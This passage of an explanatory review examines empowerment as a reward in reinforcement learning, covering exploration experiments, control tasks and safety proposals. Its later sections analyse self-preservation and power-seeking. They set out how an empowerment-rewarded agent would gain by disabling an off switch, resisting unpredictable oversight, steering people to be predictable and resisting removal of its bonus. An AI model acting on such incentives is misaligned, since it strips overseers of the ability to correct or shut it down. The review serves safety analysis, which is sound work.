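### Which designs change the final behaviour

The table assumes that the agent fully optimises its objective.

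| Design | Does it leave the best behaviour for the task unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Bonus during exploration only | Yes |
| Permanent weighted sum | Not in general; even a small weight can prevent the agent from finishing |
| Empowerment as the end value of a planning window | Not in general |
| Minimum task value or minimum empowerment | Not in general |
| Potential-based shaping over the whole episode | Yes, if the final potential is zero |
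| Potential-based shaping over a planning window | Yes, if the end value subtracts the potential |

Sometimes the designer wants to change the final behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.5, the can-collecting robot does best at its task by searching until its battery runs flat. Potential-based shaping would not change that policy at any weight, but a permanent bonus for one-step empowerment can. This empowerment is one bit when the battery is full or low and zero when it is flat, so recharging becomes better once the bonus is worth more than one can per bit. The same kind of bonus can also keep the delivery robot waiting at the door.

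## What empowerment has done in exploration and robustness experiments

Researchers have hoped that an empowerment bonus would make agents explore effectively before they have a task and keep them out of states they can't recover from. The bonus needs to bring some benefit because it can also stop a robot from ever delivering its parcel.

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about how well empowerment drives exploration. Both used Craftax Classic, a fast version of the game Crafter. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. Keller and colleagues found that rewards related to empowerment did poorly. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that an agent rewarded only for empowerment unlocked more achievements than earlier agents without a task reward.

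### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues studied which intrinsic rewards lead an agent to the experience that makes the best world model. Each of their Dreamer agents explored with one of 24 rewards. A separate policy learned the task inside the world model, using the task rewards the explorer had come across. Those task rewards did not affect the exploration or the world model. They tested the task policy before it had practised in the environment itself.

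They sorted the rewards into three families:

- Nine curiosity rewards pay for surprise, uncertainty or progress in learning.
- Four entropy rewards pay for reaching states unlike those the agent has visited before.
- Eleven competency rewards pay for control over outcomes. Four of them are versions of empowerment and seven are skill-discovery methods.

The experiments also compared three ways of learning the compressed states. The standard Dreamer reconstructs each observation, NE-Dreamer predicts the compressed form of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its state to the compressed form of the current observation.

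The first test used the standard Dreamer on 25 control tasks, in which simulated bodies and mechanisms have to balance, walk or reach for something. The agents explored for a million steps, observing their joint positions instead of camera images. Many rewards led to task policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, where agents explored from images for five million steps, the best reward led to only 51% of a task-trained agent's score, and many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family in both tests.

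Another experiment separated the effect of images from the effect of the game. Agents explored with a simulated walking body, and the researchers then trained policies for standing, walking and running in the world model learned from that exploration. When the agents saw the body through a camera, competency rewards led to much worse policies than curiosity and entropy rewards, which still worked well.

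In another experiment, new task policies practised in the environment with only the world model and stored experience carried over. In Craftax, the best reward was Never Give Up (NGU), a curiosity reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, the NGU agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well.

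To compare the families, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and rescaled the ranks from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then took the four best rewards in each family, with the world model that suited them best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. The average over all 24 rewards is 50, so the four best competency rewards were barely above average, and the other seven ranked lower.

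#### How much of this is about empowerment

A reward's family is only a rough guide to how well it will do, because rewards in the same family can perform very differently. Across nine tests of adaptation, the curiosity reward NGU gave an average gain over starting from scratch of 23.8% of a task-trained agent's score, while C-TeC, another curiosity reward, gave 0.8%. Among entropy rewards, Proto-RL gave 25.8% and a version of APT gave −1.7%.

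Keller and colleagues show the individual scores of the four versions of empowerment only as bars in charts, but readers can work out the scores on two tasks from the text. In a simulated kitchen, none of the 24 rewards led to a policy that could open a hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to one that ever turned on the bottom burner. All four versions of empowerment, like nearly all the other rewards, therefore scored zero on both tasks.

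The researchers suspect that competency rewards do poorly with images because they rely on approximations of mutual information. The four versions of empowerment are further limited because each covers a single step and may count changes in Dreamer's own memory as control. But even a perfect estimate might not have done much better, because the test rewards an agent for collecting varied experience, which Salge and colleagues had warned empowerment isn't designed to do.

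### An agent that looks for places where its skills work

The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains a skill policy and a state-seeking policy together, and each episode of training goes as follows:

1. The state-seeking policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The agent draws a skill at random and follows it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in Crafter.
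3. A classifier learns to tell which skill the agent was using from the state where the skill began and a later state.
4. The skill policy earns reward for reaching states that make its skill easy to recognise.
5. The agent averages the value of eight random skills from a given state. This average estimates the state's potential empowerment, and the state-seeking policy earns it as a reward.

Because the agent switches policies in the middle of the episode, it practises its skills where the other policy has led it. When both policies instead began training from the usual starting position, the state-seeking policy failed to find the useful places in two of the three robot tasks.

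Both of SEE's policies learn directly from experience in the environment, without planning in a world model, so its results don't show how well an empowerment reward works with a learned model. In Crafter, SEE also needs a simulator so that it can copy the game state and try several skills from the same point. These extra trials add 0.9 steps for every ordinary step and aren't counted in the reported amount of training. A world model might be able to supply the copies, but it would add its own errors.

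#### Robots, balls and blocks

In a walled arena with a ball, a simulated four-legged robot behaved differently depending on which variables the researchers counted as outcomes. When they counted all 42 numbers describing the robot and the ball, it walked to the middle of the arena, then went in different directions under different skills. When they counted only the ball's position, it walked to the ball, then kicked it in different directions under different skills. In a third task, where only the positions of three blocks counted, a gripper moved behind the blocks and stayed there until it began a skill that involved knocking them somewhere.

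The researchers compared SEE with two older estimators, Mohamed and Rezende's variational method and LatentGCE. Agents using the older estimators didn't reliably reach the centre, the ball or the blocks and stay there. When the LatentGCE agent did reach the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it should have had less control over it. The agent may have been pursuing control that existed only in its model. The researchers had to write their own versions of both methods because the full original code wasn't public. Their version of LatentGCE did find the right states for a pendulum and for a ball in a box, so the method seems to work in small systems but fail in larger ones.

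In SEE, a more flexible classifier produced higher empowerment estimates for the four-legged robot but worse behaviour, because the classifier could recognise skills from tiny differences in the state. The robot could then earn reward while barely moving. Using a more rigid classifier and adding noise to its input states limited this problem.

#### What the agent did in Crafter

In Crafter, SEE unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward. The agent received a symbolic description of its surroundings, made up of 1,345 numbers, instead of images. The paper gives the length of training as one billion steps in its text but two billion in its list of settings.

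The SEE agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear, which the researchers describe as building a house. An agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting. The SEE agent received no reward for resources, shelter or survival, which are among the things instrumental convergence predicts agents will pursue.

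The evidence for these behaviours is uneven. The achievement count is an average over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. The detailed examples of tool use, building and survival each come from a single run. For building, the researchers add episodes from the other four runs. These show that building happened in more than one run, but because the episodes were selected, they don't show how often.

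The researchers also built in the importance of materials by defining empowerment over the 12 numbers in the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because otherwise a skill that made the agent ill would have counted as control. Rewarding control over the inventory gives the agent an obvious reason to collect things. It may also give the agent a reason to place them, because placing a crafting table uses up wood and so changes the inventory. The "house" could therefore be partly a by-product of using up materials. Comparing how much the agent builds with and without enemies would help separate the two explanations.

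#### Achievements and empowerment can come apart

The achievement count is an imperfect measure of how empowered the agent became, because it covers the whole episode, including the long second part in which the agent carries out a skill. For example, in one episode the state-seeking policy collected wood, built a table and made a sword. The various skills tried from that point added a pickaxe, a planted tree, some stone, a furnace and a defeated enemy.

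A change to the skill reward shows the difference more clearly. For the reward to estimate empowerment, it has to include a term that subtracts how well other skills would explain the same outcome. This term also discourages exploration. SEE therefore leaves it out for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. The researchers tried two alternatives:

| Skill reward | Achievements | Does the final estimate track empowerment? |
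|---|---|---|
| Term left out throughout | More than 9 | No |
| Term phased in (SEE) | 7 to 8 | Yes, approximately |
| Term included throughout | Far fewer | Yes in theory, but the estimates stayed low |

The agent explored best when its reward least resembled empowerment. SEE reaches high-empowerment states partly because its reward early in training encourages it to try things out. This supports Salge and colleagues' view that empowerment complements curiosity but can't replace it.

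### How both results can hold

The two Crafter experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | 24-reward comparison | SEE |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of empowerment | Four approximations that cover one step | Learned skills, judged about 20 steps later on average |
| Outcomes that count | Changes in Dreamer's memory | 12 inventory numbers |
| What the agent sees | Images | A symbolic description |
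| Exploration | 5 million steps | 1 to 2 billion steps |
| Measure of success | Score of a new task policy trained in the world model | Achievements the agent unlocks itself |

SEE had at least 200 times as much practice as Keller and colleagues' agents, and its designers specified which part of the game was worth controlling. Keller and colleagues gave their agents no such help. They also tested a separate policy, so the exploring agent got no direct credit for what it achieved. An agent that collects materials and stays alive might do well on the measures in *Scaling Empowered Agents* and still gather repetitive experience for a world model.

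The scores aren't comparable either. NGU's 15.8 came after 500,000 steps of practice with the game's own reward, which SEE never received. The earlier best of 5.5 achievements comes from the paper that introduced C-TeC. Among the curiosity rewards for which Keller and colleagues report averages, C-TeC gave the smallest gain, so SEE may have beaten a fairly weak form of curiosity. This isn't decisive, because they tested an adapted version of C-TeC.

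Curiosity could therefore be the better choice for building a world model on a limited budget, even if empowerment can produce complex behaviour when an agent has plenty of practice and a well-chosen set of outcomes. Testing whether empowerment ever explores better than curiosity would require giving NGU a billion steps of symbolic Crafter, or putting SEE's estimator into the same Dreamer agent as the other 24 rewards.

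### Balancing without a task

Empowerment has a better record at keeping unstable systems under control. Klyubin and colleagues had used it to balance a pole on a cart. Tiomkin and colleagues made the problem harder by starting with the pole hanging down and limiting the agent's strength, so it couldn't simply push the pole up. The agent knew the equations of motion and had no task reward. At each moment it took the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment, looking only half a second ahead.

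On a simple pendulum, the agent first pushed as hard as it could, swinging the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. After about 13 seconds the pendulum reached the top, and the agent kept it there with much smaller pushes. The method also worked for a pole on a cart and for a double pendulum, which has two rods joined end to end. The agent balanced both rods upright using only a motor at the joint between them.

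An agent rewarded only at the top has difficulty learning to get there. In these systems, moving towards higher empowerment, measured over half a second, was enough to bring the agent to the top, although the whole manoeuvre took many times longer.

This success is partly a coincidence, because empowerment is highest when the pole is upright, which is also where people usually want it. If the task were to keep a pendulum hanging still, as with a crane's load, the same agent would swing it up.

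The experiments also test only a mild kind of robustness. Tiomkin and colleagues included small random disturbances in the dynamics, but the agent had the correct equations throughout. They suggest that neural networks could learn the local dynamics instead. LatentGCE already does something similar for a pendulum, but its failure in the robot arena suggests that extending this approach to larger systems is difficult.

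### Agents that learn causes

A different way to make a world model more reliable is to learn which variables affect which. An ordinary model may use every variable to predict every other one, and so pick up coincidences that fail in new situations. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, combine a causal model with an empowerment-based reward. Their method, ECL, has three stages:

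1. Train an ordinary model on all the variables, then learn a causal mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which links are real.
2. Explore with a reward based on the difference between the agent's empowerment in the masked model and in the ordinary one, and use the new data to improve the mask.
3. Use the masked model to plan for a task, with a curiosity bonus added to the task reward.

For a robot arm next to one loose block and one fixed to the table, a good mask keeps the link from the arm to the loose block and removes the link to the fixed one.

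The reward in the second stage is quite different from ordinary empowerment. Suppose four buttons lead to four different rooms and both models predict this correctly. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment under each model, so the difference is zero and the agent has no reason to go near the buttons. In practice, Cao and colleagues also drop two entropy terms from the reward and keep only the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so the agent looks for actions where the models' predictions differ. This is close to a well-known form of curiosity that rewards disagreement among several models.

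ECL learns better causal models. Cao and colleagues tested it in a game where changing one object's colour can change the colours of others. In the most complex version, they gave each mask a score that falls if it misses real causal links or includes false ones. ECL raised this score from 0.94 to 0.97 with one method of finding causes, and from 0.85 to 0.93 with another. In three simulated environments, ECL also earned more task reward than the causal and ordinary models they tested. It earned more than an existing causal method in a robot task with a distracting video in the background. They ran each experiment four times.

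The improved masks come from exploration, before the curiosity bonus applies, so they are good evidence for the second stage. The task results reflect both a better model and that bonus, so they can't be credited to empowerment alone.

#### Actions whose effects arrive late

In *DECHRL*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of an empowerment bonus more directly. They built grid games in which each action takes effect after a random delay. In one, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent has to collect wood and stone, make sticks and then a stone axe, and use the axe to mine silver ore.

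The agent learns which changes cause which others and how long each usually takes, then trains a policy for each subgoal. Its bonus, a form of effective empowerment, is the mutual information between its choice of subgoal and the later value of the item it is trying to obtain, averaged over the learned delays.

The researchers removed the bonus and left everything else in place. At the lowest of their four levels of randomness, with delays of up to four steps, the success rates over five runs were:

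| Subgoal | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stone axe | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Silver ore | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The bonus made no real difference to the easy subgoal but helped with the later ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the stone axe result without the bonus has a reported spread of 0.17, about as large as the gap between the results with and without it. The experiment also covers only one task, and the method needs a world already divided into meaningful variables, such as the number of sticks the agent has. Even so, it tests the bonus's contribution more cleanly than a comparison between entire agents.

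The full method became more competitive as delays grew longer and more random. On an iron-smelting task, it did slightly worse than an older causal method when delays were short and fairly regular, but better when they weren't. Much of this advantage probably comes from modelling the delays. In a separate experiment without an empowerment bonus, agents that used the learned delay distributions trained more efficiently than agents that assumed fixed ones.

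### A safety filter that remains a proposal

*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes using low empowerment as a warning sign to keep robots out of states from which they are unlikely to recover. The method would penalize the robot for moving towards a state with low empowerment, so a designer wouldn't have to list every dangerous state in advance.

A runtime filter would go further and check each action before the robot carries it out, using the world model to predict where the action could lead. It would replace any action too likely to leave the robot with almost no control. The can-collecting robot would then recharge a low battery even when the task reward alone favours running it flat.

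Rifel proposes testing the penalties on a pendulum and then on a robot arm that moves objects around a workspace with forbidden zones. The experiments would count collisions, successful placements and the times the robot retreats from a state where it has little control. They would also test whether it helps to start training with high penalties and lower them once the robot has learned some safe behaviour. Rifel predicts fewer safety violations but slower learning, and reports no results.

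A filter that requires a fixed minimum of empowerment would block the parcel delivery, and one based on open-loop empowerment would keep an agent off the Windy Bridge. A filter would also let dangerous actions through if its world model overestimated the robot's control.

The forbidden zones are a harder problem. A robot arm may have just as much control inside a zone as outside it, and could easily move back out, so its empowerment needn't fall when it enters. If the zone is forbidden because a person is standing there, harming that person doesn't reduce the robot's own options. Rifel also plans to use explicit penalties near the boundaries, which would deal with this, but someone would have to specify the boundaries.

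## Does a deliberate reward for control add risk?

A robot that avoids states where it has little control may stay away from cliffs and flat batteries. But a person with an off switch can also put it in such a state. The argument that a reward for control adds risk has six premises:

1. The agent earns more in states where its actions decide more of what happens.
2. Shutdown and restriction lower that quantity, while tools and resources raise it.
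3. The agent looks far enough ahead, and senses and affects enough of the world, for people's decisions to change its score.
4. In a shared world, one agent's control comes partly at the expense of another's.
5. The bonus stays active in deployment, with enough weight to change decisions.
6. The agent plans well enough to get the control it seeks.

The first premise is true by definition if the bonus is for potential empowerment. The other premises depend on the design and the environment, so a designer can try to make them false. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists similar conditions for any AI system to seek power dangerously. The system must choose and carry out plans, consider plans that involve going rogue, care about outcomes over a long enough period, and judge that the benefits of going rogue outweigh the drawbacks.

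### What an off switch costs the agent

Suppose an agent has 10 bits of empowerment at every step, earns one point per bit, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its total bonus depends on how likely people are to shut it down permanently:

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Total discounted bonus |
|---|---|
| 1% | 503 |
| 0.5% | 669 |
| 0.1% | 910 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

The agent would therefore gain about 497 points by disabling a switch that people use 1% of the time. It would leave the switch alone only if disabling it meant losing at least that many points through lower task reward or penalties.

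Oversight reduces an agent's empowerment less if the agent can predict when people will intervene. An agent with eight actions that lead to eight different outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. If a person shuts it down 10% of the time whatever it does, it has 2.7 bits. If the person shuts it down only when it takes one of two forbidden actions, it has seven distinguishable outcomes, including shutdown, or 2.81 bits. It can also avoid shutdown by never taking those two actions. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has more reason to resist a supervisor who acts unpredictably than one with clear rules.

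The evidence that empowerment leads to self-preservation and resource gathering comes from simulations. The Crafter agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* collected materials and fought off zombies, but it had no operator or off switch. The claim that such an agent would interfere with a person's off switch is an inference from the empowerment formula.

### Short horizons and narrow sensors

A short horizon can remove the incentive to seek power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and might not have time to hack into extra computers and use them.

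However, an empowerment agent has two horizons, the number of steps in the empowerment formula and the period over which it adds up rewards. If a designer shortens only the first, the agent still has an incentive to keep collecting one-step bonuses for as long as possible. The third-generation Dreamer gives half weight to rewards 230 steps away. That is 23 seconds for a robot leg that acts ten times a second, but nearly six working weeks for an agent whose every step is an hour of office work, which is long enough for a manager's decisions to matter. The designer can shorten both horizons, but then the agent won't be much use for long projects. Carlsmith expects many useful tasks to need only short horizons, but thinks that others, such as helping a company grow over five years, need longer ones.

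Designers can also limit which outcomes count toward the bonus. If a warehouse robot earns its bonus only for control over the position of shelves, it has no direct reason to control the staff. It may still have an indirect reason, because staff who can lock the shelves can take away its control over them.

Limiting the outcomes can even strengthen the argument. *Scaling Empowered Agents* recommends limiting them because an agent might otherwise earn its reward by changing things that are easy to control but meaningless. Belikov uses the phrase "camping on a toy" for an agent that finds one controllable object with many states and stays with it. Such an agent is useless, but it is also harmless if nobody else wants the toy. When a designer excludes the toy from the outcomes that count toward the reward, the agent has to seek control over things that people care about.

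### When other people's actions are noise

Suppose a robot and a person can each flip the same lamp on or off at every step. If the person flips it at random, the robot's choice doesn't change the chance that the lamp will be on, so its one-step empowerment is zero. The robot has one bit of empowerment if the person leaves the lamp alone, or if it can predict exactly when the person will flip the lamp and act accordingly.

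*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of agents with continuous actions. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions are interference. If an agent's signal has a variance of 15 and the background noise has a variance of 1, its empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits. If a neighbour's actions add interference with a variance of 4, its empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/(1 + 4)) = 1 bit. The agent could recover the lost bit by moving away, acting more forcefully, or making its neighbour stay still or behave predictably.

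The agent can use people whose reactions it can predict, so it doesn't necessarily gain by removing them. Belikov points out that empowerment can stay high when other agents are regular or submissive. An empowered agent may therefore be more likely to make people easy to steer than to want to remove them.

One agent's gain in control isn't always another's loss. Salge and colleagues describe three kinds of situation in which several agents selfishly maximise their own empowerment. In the first, one agent can gain only if another loses. In the second, selfish behaviour leaves every agent with high empowerment. In the third, the agents settle into a balance like a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its strategy alone. In one grid world, agents could sense only how many others were in each direction. Agents that evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed structures together,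 because these gave each agent more things it could sense and tell apart.

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment also gains nothing directly from another agent's loss. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes video-game characters that aim to raise their own empowerment and reduce another agent's, but their designers had to add the second aim separately.

Some evidence suggests that in cramped spaces, one agent's gain in control can come at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase one person's empowerment in simulated grids, where it could move boxes that blocked people's way. In 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, a bystander ended up with less control than when the assistant followed a reference policy, such as acting at random. The people were simulated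 too, and the assistant wasn't pursuing its own empowerment. An agent that did so could run into the same bottlenecks, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Whether the bonus lasts, and whether the agent is capable

Using the bonus only for exploration, or adding it through potential-based shaping, leaves the best behaviour for the task unchanged. In theory, this removes the premise about deployment. In practice, a receding-horizon planner stops seeking empowerment as soon as its designer sets β to zero, but a Dreamer-style actor needs retraining first and may keep habits that don't lower its reward in the new training.

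The bonus also does little harm if the agent is bad at getting control. The Crafter agent, for example, unlocked only about a third of the game's achievements, and an agent with a poor world model may pursue control that doesn't exist. But people want capable agents for other reasons and will keep improving them, so this is weak reassurance. An agent's mistakes can also be dangerous, for example if it takes over a machine because it wrongly predicts that the machine will be useful.

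### Holding control and spending it

Suppose an agent has a one-way ticket to any of seven islands. It can use the ticket or stay where it is, so it has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. Once it reaches an island it can do nothing more, so it has no empowerment. An agent that wants to be on a particular island leaves at once, but an agent rewarded only for potential empowerment keeps the ticket forever, because using it would reduce its reward from 3 bits per step to zero. If the agent also receives r points per step for being on the best island, it goes only when r is greater than 3β.

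Rewarding empowerment differs most clearly from instrumental power-seeking once a task is finished. An agent that wants servers to complete a calculation can return them when it is done, whereas an empowerment agent loses reward by returning them. The difference is smaller for open-ended goals, since an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might never return the servers either.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the agent used the empowerment it had gained only because the researchers made it switch policies partway through each episode. The state-seeking policy alone received no reward for using that control.

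#### Whether the agent ever has enough

Each doubling of the possible outcomes adds one bit of empowerment, so an extra switch is worth as much to an agent with a thousand switches as to one with ten. But the agent accepts less risk as it gains empowerment, because it has more to lose. With 3 bits, it would accept up to a 25% chance of permanent shutdown to gain one more. With 10 bits it would accept up to 9%, and with 40 bits only 2.4%.

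An agent's n-step empowerment also can't exceed the information in its own actions, which is n times log₂ of the number of actions. With the 17 actions in Crafter and a horizon of 20 steps, the limit is about 82 bits. An agent that could write on a notepad and read it back might reach this limit without controlling anything else. "Never enough" is therefore too strong for an agent with a fixed formula and set of actions. But many agents will be far below the limit, especially if the designer has excluded notepads.

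A designer can also set a lower cap, for example by giving no reward for control beyond 10 bits. This limits how much control the agent has reason to seek at any one time, but the agent still has an incentive to resist shutdown because it gains by keeping those 10 bits for longer. The earlier table still applies, so reducing the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the agent's total from 503 to 910.

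### What the bonus adds to the baseline

The proofs by Turner and colleagues depend on symmetries in the environment, and those by Turner and Tadepalli depend on being able to redirect an agent's choices by changing its goal. An empowerment bonus requires neither condition, because it gives even an agent with one fixed goal a reason to seek control.

How much risk an empowerment bonus adds depends on what the agent would have done without it. Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down permanently or enter a group of nine rooms and move freely among them. Shutdown counts as a state with its own reward, as in the power-seeking theorems. The agent's empowerment in the rooms is 3.17 bits, so a bonus of 0.1 points per bit is worth about 0.32 points per step.

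| Reward per step | Avoids shutdown without the bonus | Avoids shutdown with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent for each room and for shutdown, between 0 and 1 | 90% of goals | 99.8% of goals |
| 1 for shutdown, 0.9 for each room | No | Yes |

With random goals, most agents avoid shutdown anyway, so a bonus for control can't change many decisions about shutdown. It mainly makes agents seek control for longer and on a larger scale. An agent that has found its favourite room has no use for a tenth room, but an agent with the bonus has a reason to acquire one even if it gives no task reward. If the designers have taught the agent to prefer shutdown, the bonus gives it a motive to avoid shutdown that it didn't have before. The more sceptical someone is about instrumental convergence, the more of the remaining risk they should attribute to the bonus.

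Thorstad notes that a bias towards preserving options is different from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. A permanent empowerment bonus can create the second bias, because a less secure future has a lower expected reward. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since a small bonus won't outweigh a large penalty for harming people.

An empowerment bonus can make going rogue more or less attractive to an agent. Carlsmith compares an AI system's best rogue plan with its best ordinary plan on four points: how satisfied it is with the ordinary plan, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how much it wants to avoid failure. The bonus makes the agent want the power more. It also makes failure worse, since the agent may lose all its future bonuses, and makes the ordinary plan more attractive if the agent already has plenty of control.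 It gives the agent no dislike of lying or stealing, so any such dislike has to come from elsewhere.

#### Agents that might acquire the motive anyway

Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, argues that ordinary training might produce agents that seek power for its own sake. Many of the tasks that people train agents to complete reliably involve gaining resources or influence. Training repeatedly strengthens whatever led the agent to gain them, so the agent may come to prefer having power. For example, it might reserve extra computing time "just in case". If this is right, a deliberate bonus for control adds less risk than it seems to, because ordinary training already produces some of the same motive.

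In a comment on Turner's forum post *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, the writer gwern saw no difference between an intrinsic drive for power and an instrumental one, because a good agent should keep some savings for emergencies it can't foresee, much as people buy insurance. According to another commenter, Turner replied that the agent as a whole would want power, and not as part of a larger plan.

The island ticket shows how an experiment could separate the two motives. Once an agent knows that it needs to be on a certain island, it will use the ticket if it was keeping it as insurance, but will still hesitate if it values the ticket for its own sake. Nobody in the exchange offered such an experiment, and Turner calls the essay's predictions imprecise.

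### Would an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that even an ideal reward-maximising agent would seek power partly because it maximises empowerment. The ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed a learning version, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every plan.

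The argument compares two policies: π*, which is optimal, and ζ, Self-AIXI's current prediction of its own behaviour. It goes as follows:

1. Self-AIXI's objective includes the divergence between π* and ζ.
2. Treat π* as the true probability of the agent's actions given the outcome, and ζ as a decoder's guess at it.
3. Variational empowerment then equals the true mutual information minus this divergence.
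4. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, so the divergence shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.
5. The fully trained agent behaves like AIXI, so AIXI maximises empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence term themselves, although their abstract calls it established. They state that setting its weight, λ, to zero gives the original Self-AIXI. With the term as printed, a positive λ lowers the score of actions that π* favours more than ζ does, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. A negative λ, which the appendix uses in one place, would correct the direction.

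Treating a policy as a decoder is a larger problem. A policy gives the probability of an action before anyone sees the outcome, while a decoder gives it afterwards. If the two probabilities are equal over one step, the outcome carries no information about the action, and the mutual information is zero. For example, an optimal agent that always presses the best of four buttons has zero effective empowerment, although it could have produced 2 bits.

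Even if this step worked, a smaller divergence would only make the estimate more accurate. In the earlier example with two actions, a better decoder raised the estimate without giving the agent any more control. Only the mutual information measures control, and the argument does not show that it grows as the agent learns.

The conclusion also fails in simple cases. If AIXI gets a reward only for delivering a parcel, and delivery ends the episode, it delivers the parcel and gives up all its empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves say that the added penalty vanishes once ζ matches π*. The trained agent may still seek power, but only as a means to reward, which is ordinary instrumental convergence.

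Hayashi and Takahashi also compare two regions with the same short-term reward, and note that an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the one where it has more control. This is true of an agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment, but it doesn't show that AIXI has the same preference. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments.

### The case for an explicit term

Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) acknowledges that empowerment may sound like a recipe for the selfish, powerful machines Bostrom fears. Salge responded that a robot should also look after the empowerment of its human partner. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani aim for a robot that protects its human partner, responds to that person's actions, and also preserves itself, since a robot that doesn't protect itself may not be there to help.

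An explicit bonus is also easier to inspect than a motive within the task reward. A planner scores each plan as task reward plus β times empowerment, and its designers can record the two parts separately. They can then flag every decision that would change if β were zero. In the example where shutdown gives a reward of 1 and each room 0.9, this check would show that the agent avoided shutdown because of the bonus. An instrumental motive has no separate number to check, because the value of control is already part of the predicted task reward. Turner argues in the essay on intrinsic power-seeking that an agent that gains power to serve its user and one that gains it for itself may take the same actions, so a reward for those actions could reinforce either motive.

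Designers can also cap an explicit bonus, limit the outcomes it covers, or remove it. These advantages are strongest in a planner. In a trained actor, a single network combines what it learned from the task and from the bonus, so designers can read the bonus's formula but can't tell how much the bonus affects a particular decision.

A capable agent might also resist losing its bonus. If it judges the future by its current objective, it will predict that it would gather less control without the bonus, and will score that future lower. This is an inference from how such an agent evaluates plans, and no experiment has shown it. It suggests that designers should make the bonus easy to remove before the agent can prevent its removal.

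Defenders also argue that safety often requires avoiding irreversible states. A robot that keeps its options open has a reason not to drive off a cliff or lock itself in a room. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that impact measures, which penalise an agent for side effects, also account for the options its actions close off, but from the agent's own perspective. An empowerment bonus has the same limitation. If a robot burned an archive it would never use, people would lose the archive for good, but the robot would lose none of the control that the bonus measures.

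Permanent shutdown is irreversible for the robot even when it is safest for people. A temporary shutdown causes much less conflict. The agent that earns 10 points per step loses about 96 of its 1,000 points if it is paused for ten steps, and all of them if it is shut down permanently. It therefore has about a tenth as much reason to resist the pause, provided its world model predicts that people will switch it back on.

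## Penalising the agent's control or rewarding people's control

A designer who worries about rewarding an agent's own control can instead penalise the agent for having control or reward it for the control that people have, and researchers have tried both.

### Charging the agent for its empowerment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggests penalising empowerment as a general way to prevent side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, and nobody can list in advance everything it might damage. Subtracting some multiple of empowerment from the reward would discourage the robot from entering positions where it could easily do damage. For example, it would discourage a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if the robot didn't intend to use the water there.

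"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why penalising empowerment wouldn't quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, and very coarse control can have huge effects. An agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment. If an agent has four possible moves and someone writes down which ones it makes over five steps, it has 10 bits, though it affects only the ink on a page. The penalty can even reward destruction, since smashing a vase now removes the option of smashing it later.

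Penalising empowerment can also make an agent disable itself. At a discount factor of 0.9, the can-collecting robot normally does best to recharge. But if the penalty is more than about 0.36 cans per step for each bit of one-step empowerment, it does better to search until its battery is flat, because it then has no empowerment to be penalised.

Later work looked for narrower penalties. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) mention penalising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) consider penalising a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline, but conclude that this would miss some side effects. They add that an agent rewarded for empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would have a reason to interfere with other events in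 its environment.

### Attainable utility preservation

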